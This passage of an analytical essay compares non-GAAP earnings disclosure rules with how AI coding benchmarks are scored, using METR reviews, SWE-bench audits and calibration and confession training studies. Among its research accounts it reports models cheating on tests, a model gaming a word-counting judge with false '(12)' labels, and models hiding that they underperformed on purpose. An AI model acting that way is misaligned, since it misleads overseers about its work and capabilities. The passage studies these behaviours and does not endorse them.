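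Removing disallowed solutions may also leave an easier set of tasks. Suppose a model solves eight of ten one-hour tasks and fails two. On ten 16-hour tasks, it has one clean success, one failure and eight disallowed solutions. Its success rate is 45% (9 of 20) if the evaluator counts those eight as failures and 75% (9 of 12) if the evaluator removes them. A fitted curve partly avoids this error because it accounts for task length, but only two long tasks remain for estimating where the curve falls. METR had this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol because removing disallowed solutions left no data for several informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

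The appropriate rule depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A disallowed solution is useless to someone who needs work done within the rules, so counting it as a failure measures the model's usefulness well. But the same rule may underestimate what the model can do, which matters to someone who wants to know whether it could be dangerous. METR therefore checked the most generous figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 5 hours 15 minutes, and judged even that to be far from concerning.

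A high rate of cheating may result from a difference between how training and evaluation define success. If the automatic tests used in training accept a solution that exploits a fault, training rewards it. An evaluator who counts the same kind of solution as a failure is applying a stricter definition of success than the one the model learned from.

### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

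A solution can pass the tests without cheating and still be unusable. In SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of 500 software tasks described earlier, a model receives a report of a real problem in an open-source project and changes the code to fix it. A program then tests the result. In an actual project, a maintainer responsible for the code reads the change and decides whether to include it.

METR (2026) compared the two standards. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, along with 47 human solutions that their projects had already accepted. They were not told whether a person or a model had written each change. The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the human solutions. METR used this rate as the baseline for human disagreement, so a model whose changes were acceptable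 on 34% of tasks received an adjusted score of 50%.

Maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests, even after this adjustment. The models' adjusted scores averaged 24.2 percentage points lower than their automatic test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

Some of the rejected changes were badly written or didn't follow the project's conventions. Others passed every test but broke something else in the program or didn't fix the problem. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models, a difference the tests alone would not have shown.

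The models had one attempt and no chance to respond to criticism, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. The review was also artificial in ways that could affect the gap. The maintainers couldn't run the usual automatic checks and might have recognized some old human solutions. But METR told them not to reject a change for lacking new tests, which made the review easier for the models.

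METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. In a small check, maintainers accepted such a change for only one of 27 problems. The evidence on progress over time is weaker. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but most of that difference disappeared when METR included only models that had been the best available at release.

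An earlier METR study also found that a model's performance dropped substantially when people judged its work as a whole instead of scoring it with tests. That study used 18 much harder tasks, whose human solutions changed more than 500 lines of code on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. METR's own staff did the reviewing, and they tested only one model.

Training mostly rewards passing tests, because a program can run tests millions of times but maintainers cannot review millions of changes. Developers seldom publish their training tasks, but METR expects them to be quite similar to SWE-bench Verified, according to its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The training target is therefore largely the same as what the benchmark measures, and both differ from what maintainers want. An evaluator who asks maintainers to judge the code gets closer to measuring the intended quality, but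 scores the model on something different from what it was trained to do. A low score from maintainers may then mean that the model never learned their standards, even if it could follow them.

### How much can 23 missing tasks matter?

The tasks that an evaluator leaves out can affect the score too, but only within limits, as the earlier example of a 477-task test showed. For any benchmark, suppose a model scores s on n tasks from a full set of N. If it failed every missing task, its score on the full set would be

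s × n / N

and if it solved every one, the score would be

(s × n + N − n) / N

The distance between the two is (N − n) / N, the share of tasks left out.

| Evaluator | Tasks used | Tasks left out | Width of the possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for GPT-5 | 477 | 23 | 4.6 points |
| Epoch AI | 484 | 16 | 3.2 points |
| Anthropic, for Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 489 | 11 | 2.2 points |
| Anthropic, for later models | 500 | 0 | 0 |

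OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on 477 of the 500 tasks. Its score on all 500 would be between 71.5%, if it failed all 23 omitted tasks, and 76.1%, if it solved them all. The score could fall by 3.4 points but rise by only 1.2 because GPT-5 had solved most of the 477.

The actual change depends on how the model would do on the missing tasks. If u is the share of them it would solve, then

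score on the smaller set − score on the full set = (N − n) / N × (s − u)

If GPT-5 solved half of the 23 missing tasks, its full score would be about 1.1 points lower than the reported one. This small difference could reverse a close comparison. Another model that scored 74.5% on all 500 tasks would appear slightly behind GPT-5, but GPT-5 would stay ahead on the full set only if it solved at least 16 of the 23.

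Epoch AI expects its 16 exclusions to have much less effect than the 3.2-point maximum, which would require a model to solve all the included tasks and none of the excluded ones. Models had solved 11 of the 16 in an earlier set of public runs, so most of them were possible. Leaving out the same tasks would have changed GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard only from 59.9% to 59.8%, which means that s and u in the formula were almost equal.

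These are good reasons to disregard Epoch's exclusions in most comparisons, but they don't cover all of OpenAI's 23. Epoch's evidence also comes from weaker models than today's leading ones. As a model approaches a perfect score on the included tasks, s rises, and the excluded tasks it still can't solve matter more.

Other parts of the test can have larger effects. In February 2026, Epoch upgraded the program that runs its SWE-bench agents, the test environments and the limits on how much text a model could use. Scores improved significantly on the same tasks. Epoch reran key models and now shows only the new version's results by default. This avoids the kind of false trend that I/B/E/S created when it redefined its actuals and left the old ones in the same series.

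### Tasks that no correct solution can pass

Some tasks in SWE-bench Verified are faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a February 2026 audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each task. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

| Fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 audited | Share of all 500 |
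|---|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| Tests demand something the description leaves out | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |

In one task, the tests called a new function by a name that was not in the description. A model could fix the problem correctly and still fail by choosing another name.

The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited. OpenAI selected tasks that were hard for o3, and faulty tasks are likely to be hard, so the rate can't be extended to the whole benchmark. The faulty tasks it found make up about 16% of the whole set, compared with Epoch's earlier estimate of 5 to 10%. The true share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. Few of those probably have tests that are too strict, because o3 regularly passed them, but many could have tests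 that are too lax, a problem METR's maintainers found when they rejected code that had passed.

If no model could solve any of the 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. That would leave little room for improvement over the best published score at the time, 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning included details from the project's release notes that helped it meet a requirement missing from the task description. All the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce parts of some tasks or their original solutions. An overly strict test therefore lowers every score and also gives an advantage to models that saw the original solution in training.

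Dropping the faulty tasks would fix part of this, but the choice of which tasks to audit could create a new bias. Suppose models X and Y each solve 70 of 100 tasks. An evaluator examines X's 30 failures, finds ten faulty tasks and drops them. If Y had passed five of those ten, X now scores 70 out of 90 (78%) and Y scores 65 out of 90 (72%). Y's failures may include just as many faulty tasks, but the evaluator hasn't looked for them.

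When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro in its place. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks are also broken, and withdraws the recommendation. AI agents with human supervision identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of these passes could be incomplete solutions, since OpenAI found that some tests check too little of the requested feature.

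### Who decides what counts?

AI developers can influence what an evaluator publishes, for example by choosing which models to submit. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers. They found that a few developers could test many private versions and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

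The highest of several noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck. Suppose a developer submits ten equally good versions, and their ratings vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest rating will be about 15 points above the true level. With 27 versions, the excess grows to about 20. If the versions differ in quality, part of the top version's lead is real, but readers can't tell how much without knowing how many versions the developer tried. Companies can choose which costs to exclude from a quarter's profit, but they can't repeat the quarter and report the best result.

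Developers can also control what an outside evaluator publishes. METR needed OpenAI's approval for its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol because they drew on confidential information. METR understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as robust formal oversight. After METR published its report on GPT-5, Sato, a METR staff member, listed what had been removed, such as longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said none of it affected the conclusions.

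METR has since negotiated more freedom in some of its work. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to internal models but had no right to approve the final text. They could still redact confidential information, or withdraw from the project without METR disclosing it. METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

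These arrangements haven't stopped METR from criticizing developers. In its review of an Anthropic report on the risk of AI automating research, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but called the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of the model and counted one missing answer as a "no", which could matter because the survey was small. In October 2026, Anthropic had the right to veto or redact another METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it made no redactions.

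### The redacted evidence on Anthropic's research

The redactions were much more extensive in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study published in November of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

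METR's estimate of acceleration depended on which models it included and what it assumed about task difficulty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's main analysis used a score combining many benchmarks and found an acceleration of 1.9 times, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most fitted the data about equally well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

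METR also relied on evidence besides benchmarks, so this spread does not refute its judgement. But readers can't see much of the evidence that led METR to choose a factor of two. In a letter to a committee of the British House of Commons on December 4, 2026, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. White described this as a trade-off and declined to give the committee the unredacted version.

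Redacting evidence differs from excluding a cost from earnings. When AT&T excluded $0.44 of costs per share, its headline profit changed, but readers could find the costs in the same press release and subtract them. METR used the evidence that Anthropic later redacted to reach its estimate, so the redactions did not change the estimate but kept readers from checking it. METR did have the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them.

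Data providers and AI evaluators also depend on continued dealings with the companies they cover, but with different effects. I/B/E/S collects forecasts from many analysts and can record the actual result whether or not the company likes it. A company must deal with I/B/E/S again every quarter, so it has a reason to make honest suggestions. METR can test public models without permission, but it needs a developer's cooperation to see unreleased models or internal data. The developer can refuse, so the repeated dealings put more pressure on the evaluator.

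Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and said that evaluators should not depend on the company financially. Wider access would improve METR's own estimates, but readers would still see only what Anthropic allowed METR to publish.

A silent withdrawal is harder to detect than a redaction. If a fifth company had joined the pilot for the *Frontier Risk Report* and left after seeing a bad result, the published report would still have listed four participants.

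## Did disclosure rules make company-defined earnings more trustworthy?

When AT&T announced earnings of $0.05 a share for the end of 2001, no US rule specifically required it to show how that figure related to its GAAP loss of $0.39. The SEC had reminded companies in December 2001 that antifraud laws also covered "pro forma" figures in earnings releases (Deloitte, *Overview and History of the SEC's Guidance on Non-GAAP Measures and Metrics*). But the SEC could then act only by proving that a company intended to mislead investors, according to Black, Christensen and colleagues in *Has the Regulation of Non-GAAP Disclosures Influenced Managers' Use of Aggressive Earnings Exclusions?* After several corporate scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002 and instructed the SEC to write stricter rules.

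### What US companies must show

The main result was Regulation G, which took effect on March 28, 2003. It applies whenever a listed company discloses material information that includes a non-GAAP measure, whether in a press release or on a call. Under the SEC's *Conditions for Use of Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2003), the company must also give the most directly comparable GAAP figure and a reconciliation showing how the two figures differ. It must not disclose a measure that is misleading in context.

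The duty to reconcile is weaker for forecasts. A company must provide the reconciling numbers only if it can get them without unreasonable effort. Otherwise it must identify what is missing and say how much that is likely to matter. The exception is significant because managers influence analysts' definitions mainly through forecasts.

A second rule, Item 10(e) of Regulation S-K, requires a company to present the GAAP figure at least as prominently as its own adjusted figure in formal filings and quarterly earnings releases. The SEC staff object if a headline gives adjusted profit first, if a company calls its adjusted profit a "record" without describing the GAAP result just as prominently, or if a reconciliation starts from the adjusted figure. Today, AT&T could not put the $0.05 in a headline without putting the loss before it, and its reconciliation would have to start at −$0.39 and add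 back $0.18 and $0.26.

Item 10(e) also bars a company from excluding a cost as "non-recurring" if a similar cost arose in the past two years or is reasonably likely to arise in the next two. The SEC staff apply this ban only to the label. A company that closes factories every year can't call the closing costs non-recurring, but it can exclude them under another description if the resulting figure is not misleading.

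### The staff interpretations of 2010, 2016 and 2022

The SEC staff explain how they apply these rules in non-binding questions and answers. In January 2010, they replaced their earlier guidance with a version that the working paper *Market reaction to Non-GAAP Earnings around SEC regulation* describes as more relaxed. One answer confirms that a company may publish a measure its managers do not use to run the business.

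The staff's May 2016 answers were stricter. They warned that a figure can be misleading if it excludes a cost this year but included similar costs last year, unless the company discloses and explains the change. A figure can also be misleading if it excludes one-off losses but keeps one-off gains from the same period.

In December 2022, the staff wrote that an operating cost counts as recurring even if it arises only occasionally and at irregular intervals. They said a measure could be misleading if, for example, it excluded normal, recurring cash operating costs. Stock compensation, one of the most common exclusions, uses no cash, so this example does not cover it. The staff added that some measures are so misleading that even a detailed explanation cannot correct them.

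The staff had not revised these answers by June 2026. Ho (2025) reports in *SEC Officials* that the SEC still often wrote to companies about misleading measures. Some companies had defended a measure by saying that their managers used it or investors expected it. An SEC official replied that such reasons are generally not enough.

Larger changes are possible. Regulation S-K contains the prominence rule, and in *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), the SEC's chairman invited proposals to revise the regulation so that it no longer compels companies to disclose immaterial information. The SEC also proposed semiannual reporting in May 2026, but Atkins (2026) noted that companies would still decide how often to issue earnings releases, where non-GAAP figures often appear.

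### What IFRS 18 adds from 2027

Many companies outside the United States follow the standards of the International Accounting Standards Board. Its new standard, IFRS 18, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers management-defined performance measures. These are subtotals of income and expenses that a company uses in public, outside its financial statements, to convey management's view of the whole company's performance (IFRS Foundation, 2026). Subtotals that the standards already list or require do not count. Adjusted operating profit would usually qualify, but free cash flow would not, because it is not a subtotal of income and expenses.

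A company must disclose all these measures in a single note to its financial statements. The note explains why the company reports each measure, how it calculates the measure and what has changed, and reconciles the measure to a subtotal that the standards define. The IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 18 Presentation and Disclosure in Financial Statements* (2024) gives this example:

| | Operating profit | Profit from continuing operations |
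|---|---|---|
| Figure under the standards | 57,000 | 32,100 |
| Impairment losses (write-downs of assets) | +6,100 | +6,100 |
| Restructuring expenses | +3,800 | +3,211 |
| Gains on the sale of property and equipment | −1,800 | −1,503 |
| Company's adjusted figure | 65,100 | 39,908 |

The second column is after tax. The restructuring reduced the company's tax by 589, so excluding its cost adds 3,211 to profit instead of 3,800. The same exclusions raise operating profit by 14% and profit from continuing operations by 24%.

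EY's *A closer look at IFRS 18* (2025) explains that the note is part of the financial statements, so the company's auditors have to examine it. By contrast, Black and colleagues point out that US rules prohibit companies from putting non-GAAP measures in their GAAP statements or the accompanying notes, which keeps these measures outside the audit.

Auditors can check that the excluded amounts match the company's books, that the reconciliation adds up and that the note covers every measure it should. They do not decide whether a fair view of profit should include restructuring costs. The note must state that the measures reflect management's view and may not be comparable with other companies' similar measures, according to IFRScommunity's *Presentation and Disclosure of Management-Defined Performance Measures (MPMs)*.

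The committee that interprets the standards tentatively concluded in 2026 that a management-defined measure can include hypothetical income and expenses. Disclosure Hub's *More on management-defined performance measures* (2026) gives the example of what net profit would have been without a pandemic or a geopolitical conflict. A company that published such a figure would have to explain and reconcile it. The SEC staff would be more likely to object to it, because they may treat a measure as misleading if its adjustments change how GAAP recognizes revenue or costs.

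### What each requirement can prevent

| Practice | Requirement that addresses it | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a cost without showing it | Reconciliation | Leave it out openly |
| Announcing only adjusted profit in a headline | Equal prominence | Announce both figures |
| Excluding a cost in one year but not the next | Consistency | Change the definition and explain why |
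| Misstating the size of an exclusion | Audit, under IFRS 18 | Choose which items to exclude |

Consistency matters even when each year's reconciliation is correct. Suppose a company earns $1.00 a share in two successive years, after legal costs of $0.10 a share in each. If it excludes these costs only in the second year, its adjusted profit appears to grow by 10%, from $1.00 to $1.10 a share. A reader who sees only the second year's reconciliation will not notice that the company changed what it excludes.

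None of the four requirements forces a company to count a particular cost. The general ban on misleading measures can, but the SEC has to judge each case on its facts.

### What changed after Regulation G

Black and colleagues examined companies' own figures from before and after the reform. They searched press releases from 1998 to 2006 and read the 106,638 that might contain an adjusted profit figure. Their final sample was the 8,136 quarterly announcements that contained one and had complete data. They divided the sample at July 2002, when Congress passed the Act, because they expected companies to respond then, before Regulation G took effect.

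They measured two signs of aggressive reporting. In the first, a manager excluded recurring costs that analysts had included, as inferred from the I/B/E/S actual. In the second, a company's own earnings figure met the consensus forecast but the I/B/E/S actual fell short.

| Share of announcements | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Manager excluded recurring costs that analysts kept | 21.3% | 17.1% |
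| Company's figure met the forecast but the I/B/E/S actual missed it | 4.9% | 4.3% |

The first practice became about a fifth less common. The second difference was not statistically significant, so the study only weakly supports its conclusion that companies became less likely to reach forecasts in this way. The results were similar among companies that published adjusted figures in both periods, so the improvement did not come only from the more aggressive companies no longer publishing them.

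Managers also excluded depreciation, amortization, and research and development less often, and stock compensation, interest, and taxes more often. Other researchers found that fewer companies published non-GAAP figures immediately after the reform, but that the number then rose steadily. Black and colleagues suggest that some managers may have come to see Regulation G as a safe harbor that let them publish adjusted figures without legal risk if they followed its format.

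### Costs that moved and figures that disappeared

Kolev, Marquardt and McVay (2008) found that recurring exclusions became less predictive of later earnings after the SEC intervened, which suggests that companies were choosing them more carefully. But the quality of exclusions labeled as special items fell. *Market reaction to Non-GAAP Earnings around SEC regulation* reports their explanation that managers may have moved recurring costs into the special category. Companies that shifted from other exclusions to special items had lower-quality special items afterwards, which fits this explanation. A reconciliation would show such a cost, but under a label that makes it look temporary.

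Two 2014 studies, one by Curtis, McVay and Whipple and the other by Baumker, Biggs, McVay and Pierce, found that some companies stopped publishing an adjusted figure when it would make them look worse. Suppose a company earns $1.20 a share under GAAP, including a one-off gain of $0.20. An adjusted figure of $1.00 would help investors, but a company that publishes only the $1.20 has nothing to reconcile. The SEC staff's later warning about excluding losses but not gains doesn't solve this problem, because it applies only to companies that publish a non-GAAP measure.

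### Why a before-and-after comparison can mislead

Regulation G applied to nearly all listed US companies at once, so researchers had no obvious unaffected group like the one Bochkay and colleagues used to study the 2009 change at Thomson Reuters.

The years before the reform also included the downturn of 2000 to 2002, while the economy grew after the reform. This difference alone could have lowered the second measure used by Black and colleagues, which counts rescued forecasts as a share of all announcements. Suppose companies miss the forecast on the I/B/E/S basis in 30% of quarters during a downturn and 20% during a recovery, and managers turn 15% of those misses into successes in both periods by excluding more costs. The measure would fall from 4.5% to 3% even though managers' behavior had not changed.

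Accounting rules also changed. Companies stopped amortizing goodwill around 2002, so many no longer had that cost to exclude. The share of announcements that excluded depreciation or amortization peaked at 62% in 2001, and some of its later fall would have happened without the disclosure reform. From mid-2005, another rule required companies to count stock compensation as an expense, which gave them a new cost to exclude. Black and colleagues left out the quarters after that change and still found that managers were more likely than before the disclosure reform to exclude stock compensation that analysts kept, but the result was weaker.

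Their first measure can also improve if only the analysts change. A manager who excludes stock compensation counts as aggressive only until analysts exclude it too. This probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because the average amount that managers excluded also fell. But the economic recovery could have reduced that amount by leaving companies with fewer losses and write-downs to exclude.

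It is also hard to tell whether the 2010 interpretations themselves improved exclusions. *Market reaction to Non-GAAP Earnings around SEC regulation* applies the predictive test described earlier, with the next year's operating earnings as the outcome. The coefficient on exclusions moved closer to zero both times, from −1.275 to −1.031 after Regulation G and from −1.096 to −0.972 after the 2010 interpretations. The paper treats both changes as improvements, although the SEC tightened its rules with Regulation G and relaxed its guidance in 2010. Greater freedom may have helped managers choose better exclusions, but a trend running through both periods would produce the same pattern.

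Other results in the paper are less clear. For special items alone, the coefficient went from −2.094 to 3.919 after Regulation G. The paper also calls this an improvement, though the coefficient ended up further from zero. In further tests, the finding that exclusions became less useful for reaching forecasts was "weak at best".

The paper also uses I/B/E/S actuals in place of companies' own figures. Thomson Reuters made its 2009 change only three months before the new interpretations. The change added unexpected items, which are mostly temporary, to the exclusions, so the exclusions would have looked more temporary even if companies had not changed their reporting.

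## Which choices in training and evaluation reduce the mismatch?

Regulation G and IFRS 18 let companies define their own profit figures but require them to show how they calculated each one. No comparable rule binds AI developers or evaluators, so reducing the mismatch is up to them. Developers can change what they reward, and evaluators can change what they record and publish.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence along with correctness

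Training with a fixed penalty for wrong answers teaches a model a single confidence threshold for answering, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out. With a penalty of 1, the model learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, which is too often for an evaluator who uses a penalty of 3. If the model instead gives a reliable probability with each answer, the evaluator can apply any threshold afterwards, and the penalty used in training matters much less.

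Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to do this. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and its reward is

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A correct answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the average reward is

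p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

The model maximizes its expected reward by stating q = p, which makes that reward p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. The calibration part alone averages −p(1 − p), which is −0.24 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right. A deliberately absurd answer with zero confidence scores higher, at 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models learn to give such answers. In one test, training on calibration alone cut accuracy from 31% to 0.6%, while calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.01. An evaluator who recorded only calibration error would have rated this model nearly perfect.

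*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) concludes that the reward must give correctness more weight than calibration. If calibration counted double, the average reward at q = p would be 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below 0.5, so a deliberate error would earn more on average than an answer with a 40% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues weight the two equally, which is the limit. Their reward still favours the answer more likely to be right, but only slightly when every answer is unlikely to be right. Raising p from 1% to 5% adds 0.0024 to the average reward, compared with 0.04 under a reward for correctness alone.

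They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from two passages. They had removed one or both of those passages from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They trained another version on mathematics problems. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and the success rate.

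| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy: correctness reward → combined reward | Calibration error: correctness reward → combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other benchmarks | 53.9% → 56.2% | 0.46 → 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other benchmarks | 52.5% → 50.9% | 0.49 → 0.25 |

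Calibration improved greatly on every set of tests, with little or no loss of accuracy, but it remained poor on kinds of questions the model had not trained on. A calibration error of 0.21 could mean that answers given with 80% confidence are right only 59% of the time. An evaluator who used a 75% confidence threshold would then accept many answers that the model should have withheld.

The method also makes answers longer. The HotpotQA model wrote an average of 249 tokens per question, compared with 92 for the model trained on correctness. Leaving out the model's written analysis of its uncertainty cut the average to 113 tokens but raised the calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09. In mathematics, a short warm-up on examples of such analysis gave the best calibration on other benchmarks, but accuracy there fell to 43.8%, from 47.8% before any of this training.

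A developer could instead reward abstention directly, but *Abstention as an Action* warns that such training can collapse. If a model declines a question in every practice attempt, all the attempts earn the same reward, as they do when every answer is wrong. A model that has learned to decline everything may therefore never learn to answer again.

### Rewarding the admission of a fault separately

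If a model cheats on a task and admits it, it usually loses the reward for the task, so ordinary training discourages the admission. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes training a model to follow its main answer with a confession, a second output about whether it did what it should have done. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and what the model confesses does not lower the reward for its main answer.

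*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model that learns to cheat on a task might not learn to cheat on its confession too. Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests, and exploiting a fault in them has a 50% chance. Training will favour the exploit. A false confession might also fool its judge half the time, but a true one is easy to write and verify, since the model can show what it did. Training will therefore favour honest confessions as long as they convince the judge more than half the time. This incentive would stop working if the judge became easier to fool or true confessions were hard to confirm.

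The researchers tested the idea with a judge that was bad at counting words. One task required a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that were not 12 words long, and the judge got worse at detecting broken rules as training went on. The same judge scored the confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

On several tests that the training had not covered, the model's confessions changed little after training when it had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, the trained model more often admitted that it had failed an objective, where the earlier version had said it was unsure. Results got worse on one test, in which the model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below the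 limit. The decline therefore depends partly on how strictly the evaluator defined a confession.

*Spilling the Beans* (Li et al., 2026) used a related method, training models to admit factual mistakes and then questioning models that had hidden objectives. With this training, the F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives detected with the share of detections that were correct, was 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0 without it. The wrong answers that the model admitted to in training came from outside the model. When *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on* used the model's own wrong answers, which seems closer to a real confession, the training was less effective. The benefits may therefore depend on details that nobody yet understands well.

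Confessions report misbehaviour after it has happened and do not by themselves prevent it. They also need testing in situations where a model without confession training would deny what it did, because otherwise an honest confession may only show that the model was already honest. *Split Personality Training* (2026) suggests that confession training could in theory make a model less capable, because it changes the same weights the model uses for ordinary work. The paper's method avoids this by putting the honest behaviour in an add-on that is switched off while the model works.

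### Scoring the same answers under both rules

When a developer discloses its training rule, an evaluator can score the same answers with both that rule and its own. The HotpotQA results of Damani and colleagues allow this comparison. The average reward under their rule is accuracy minus the Brier score. The Brier score was 0.37 for the model trained on correctness and 0.21 for the model trained with their rule.

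| Model's training | Accuracy | Accuracy minus Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.630 | 0.26 |
| Correctness and calibration | 0.621 | 0.41 |

Each model ranks first under the rule its developers used. An evaluator who recorded only accuracy would conclude that calibration training had slightly harmed the model, and would miss the much larger gain in calibration. The second column is also an unfair test of the first model, because that model stated its confidence only when the evaluators' prompt requested it, and its training had not rewarded it for doing so accurately.

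Scoring the answers again under the training rule takes very little work if the evaluator has kept them and the model stated its confidence. But developers seldom publish the rewards they train with. An evaluator who doesn't know the training rule can use an open rubric, which tells the model how its answers will be scored, though the model may fail to follow it.

### Fixing exclusions before seeing the results

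An evaluator who sees the scores before deciding which tasks to exclude can easily find more faults in the tasks that a favoured model failed. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the exclusions, and the reasons for them, in advance. A useful rule is to drop any task whose reference solution fails on the evaluator's machines, because the evaluator can apply it without running any models.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends preregistration, in which evaluators write, review and approve their experiments and a draft report before they gain access to the model. It also advises evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on one set of tasks and report results from another. As a starting point, it suggests reserving 20 to 30% of tasks for the reported results.

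This separation makes the result less precise. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, it could leave only 100 for the final score. A score of 80% would then have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points on all 500. The Network notes that an evaluator with a very large benchmark needs a smaller share of it for adjustments.

When an evaluation departs from its plan, the evaluator can report the planned and unplanned results separately. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a study of models that take forbidden shortcuts, registered five models for one experiment and added two more after completing it. It reported the 240 additional runs as exploratory and kept them out of the main tests. Similarly, an evaluator who discovers a faulty task late can publish both the score on all the planned tasks and the score without the faulty one.

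### Building a reconciliation

Suppose a developer announces that its model scored 80.0% on a benchmark of 500 tasks. The score comes from 360 successes on 450 tasks. Twenty of the successes used methods that the rules did not allow, and the developer left out 50 tasks, of which the model can solve ten. A reconciliation leads from the headline to the full benchmark:

| | Successes | Tasks | Score |
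|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | 360 | 450 | 80.0% |
| Remove 20 disallowed solutions from the successes | −20 | 0 | |
| Subtotal | 340 | 450 | 75.6% |
| Restore 50 excluded tasks, ten of them solved | +10 | +50 | |
| Full benchmark | 350 | 500 | 70.0% |

The table needs counts as well as percentages, because "removing" a disallowed solution could also mean dropping the task, which would make the subtotal 340 of 430, or 79.1%. The size of each adjustment in percentage points also depends on which one comes first. In the table, removing the disallowed solutions lowers the score by 4.4 points, and restoring the excluded tasks then lowers it by 5.6. If the developer restores the excluded tasks first, that step lowers the score by 6.0 points and removing the disallowed solutions lowers it by 4.0. The total is 10 points either way. Adjustments to earnings don't have this problem, because a company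 adds and subtracts dollars.

The final row still counts the 20 disputed runs as failures. An evaluator can show the alternatives beside it:

| Treatment of the 20 disallowed solutions | Successes | Tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 350 | 500 | 70.0% |
| Dropped with their tasks | 350 | 480 | 72.9% |
| Counted as successes | 370 | 500 | 74.0% |

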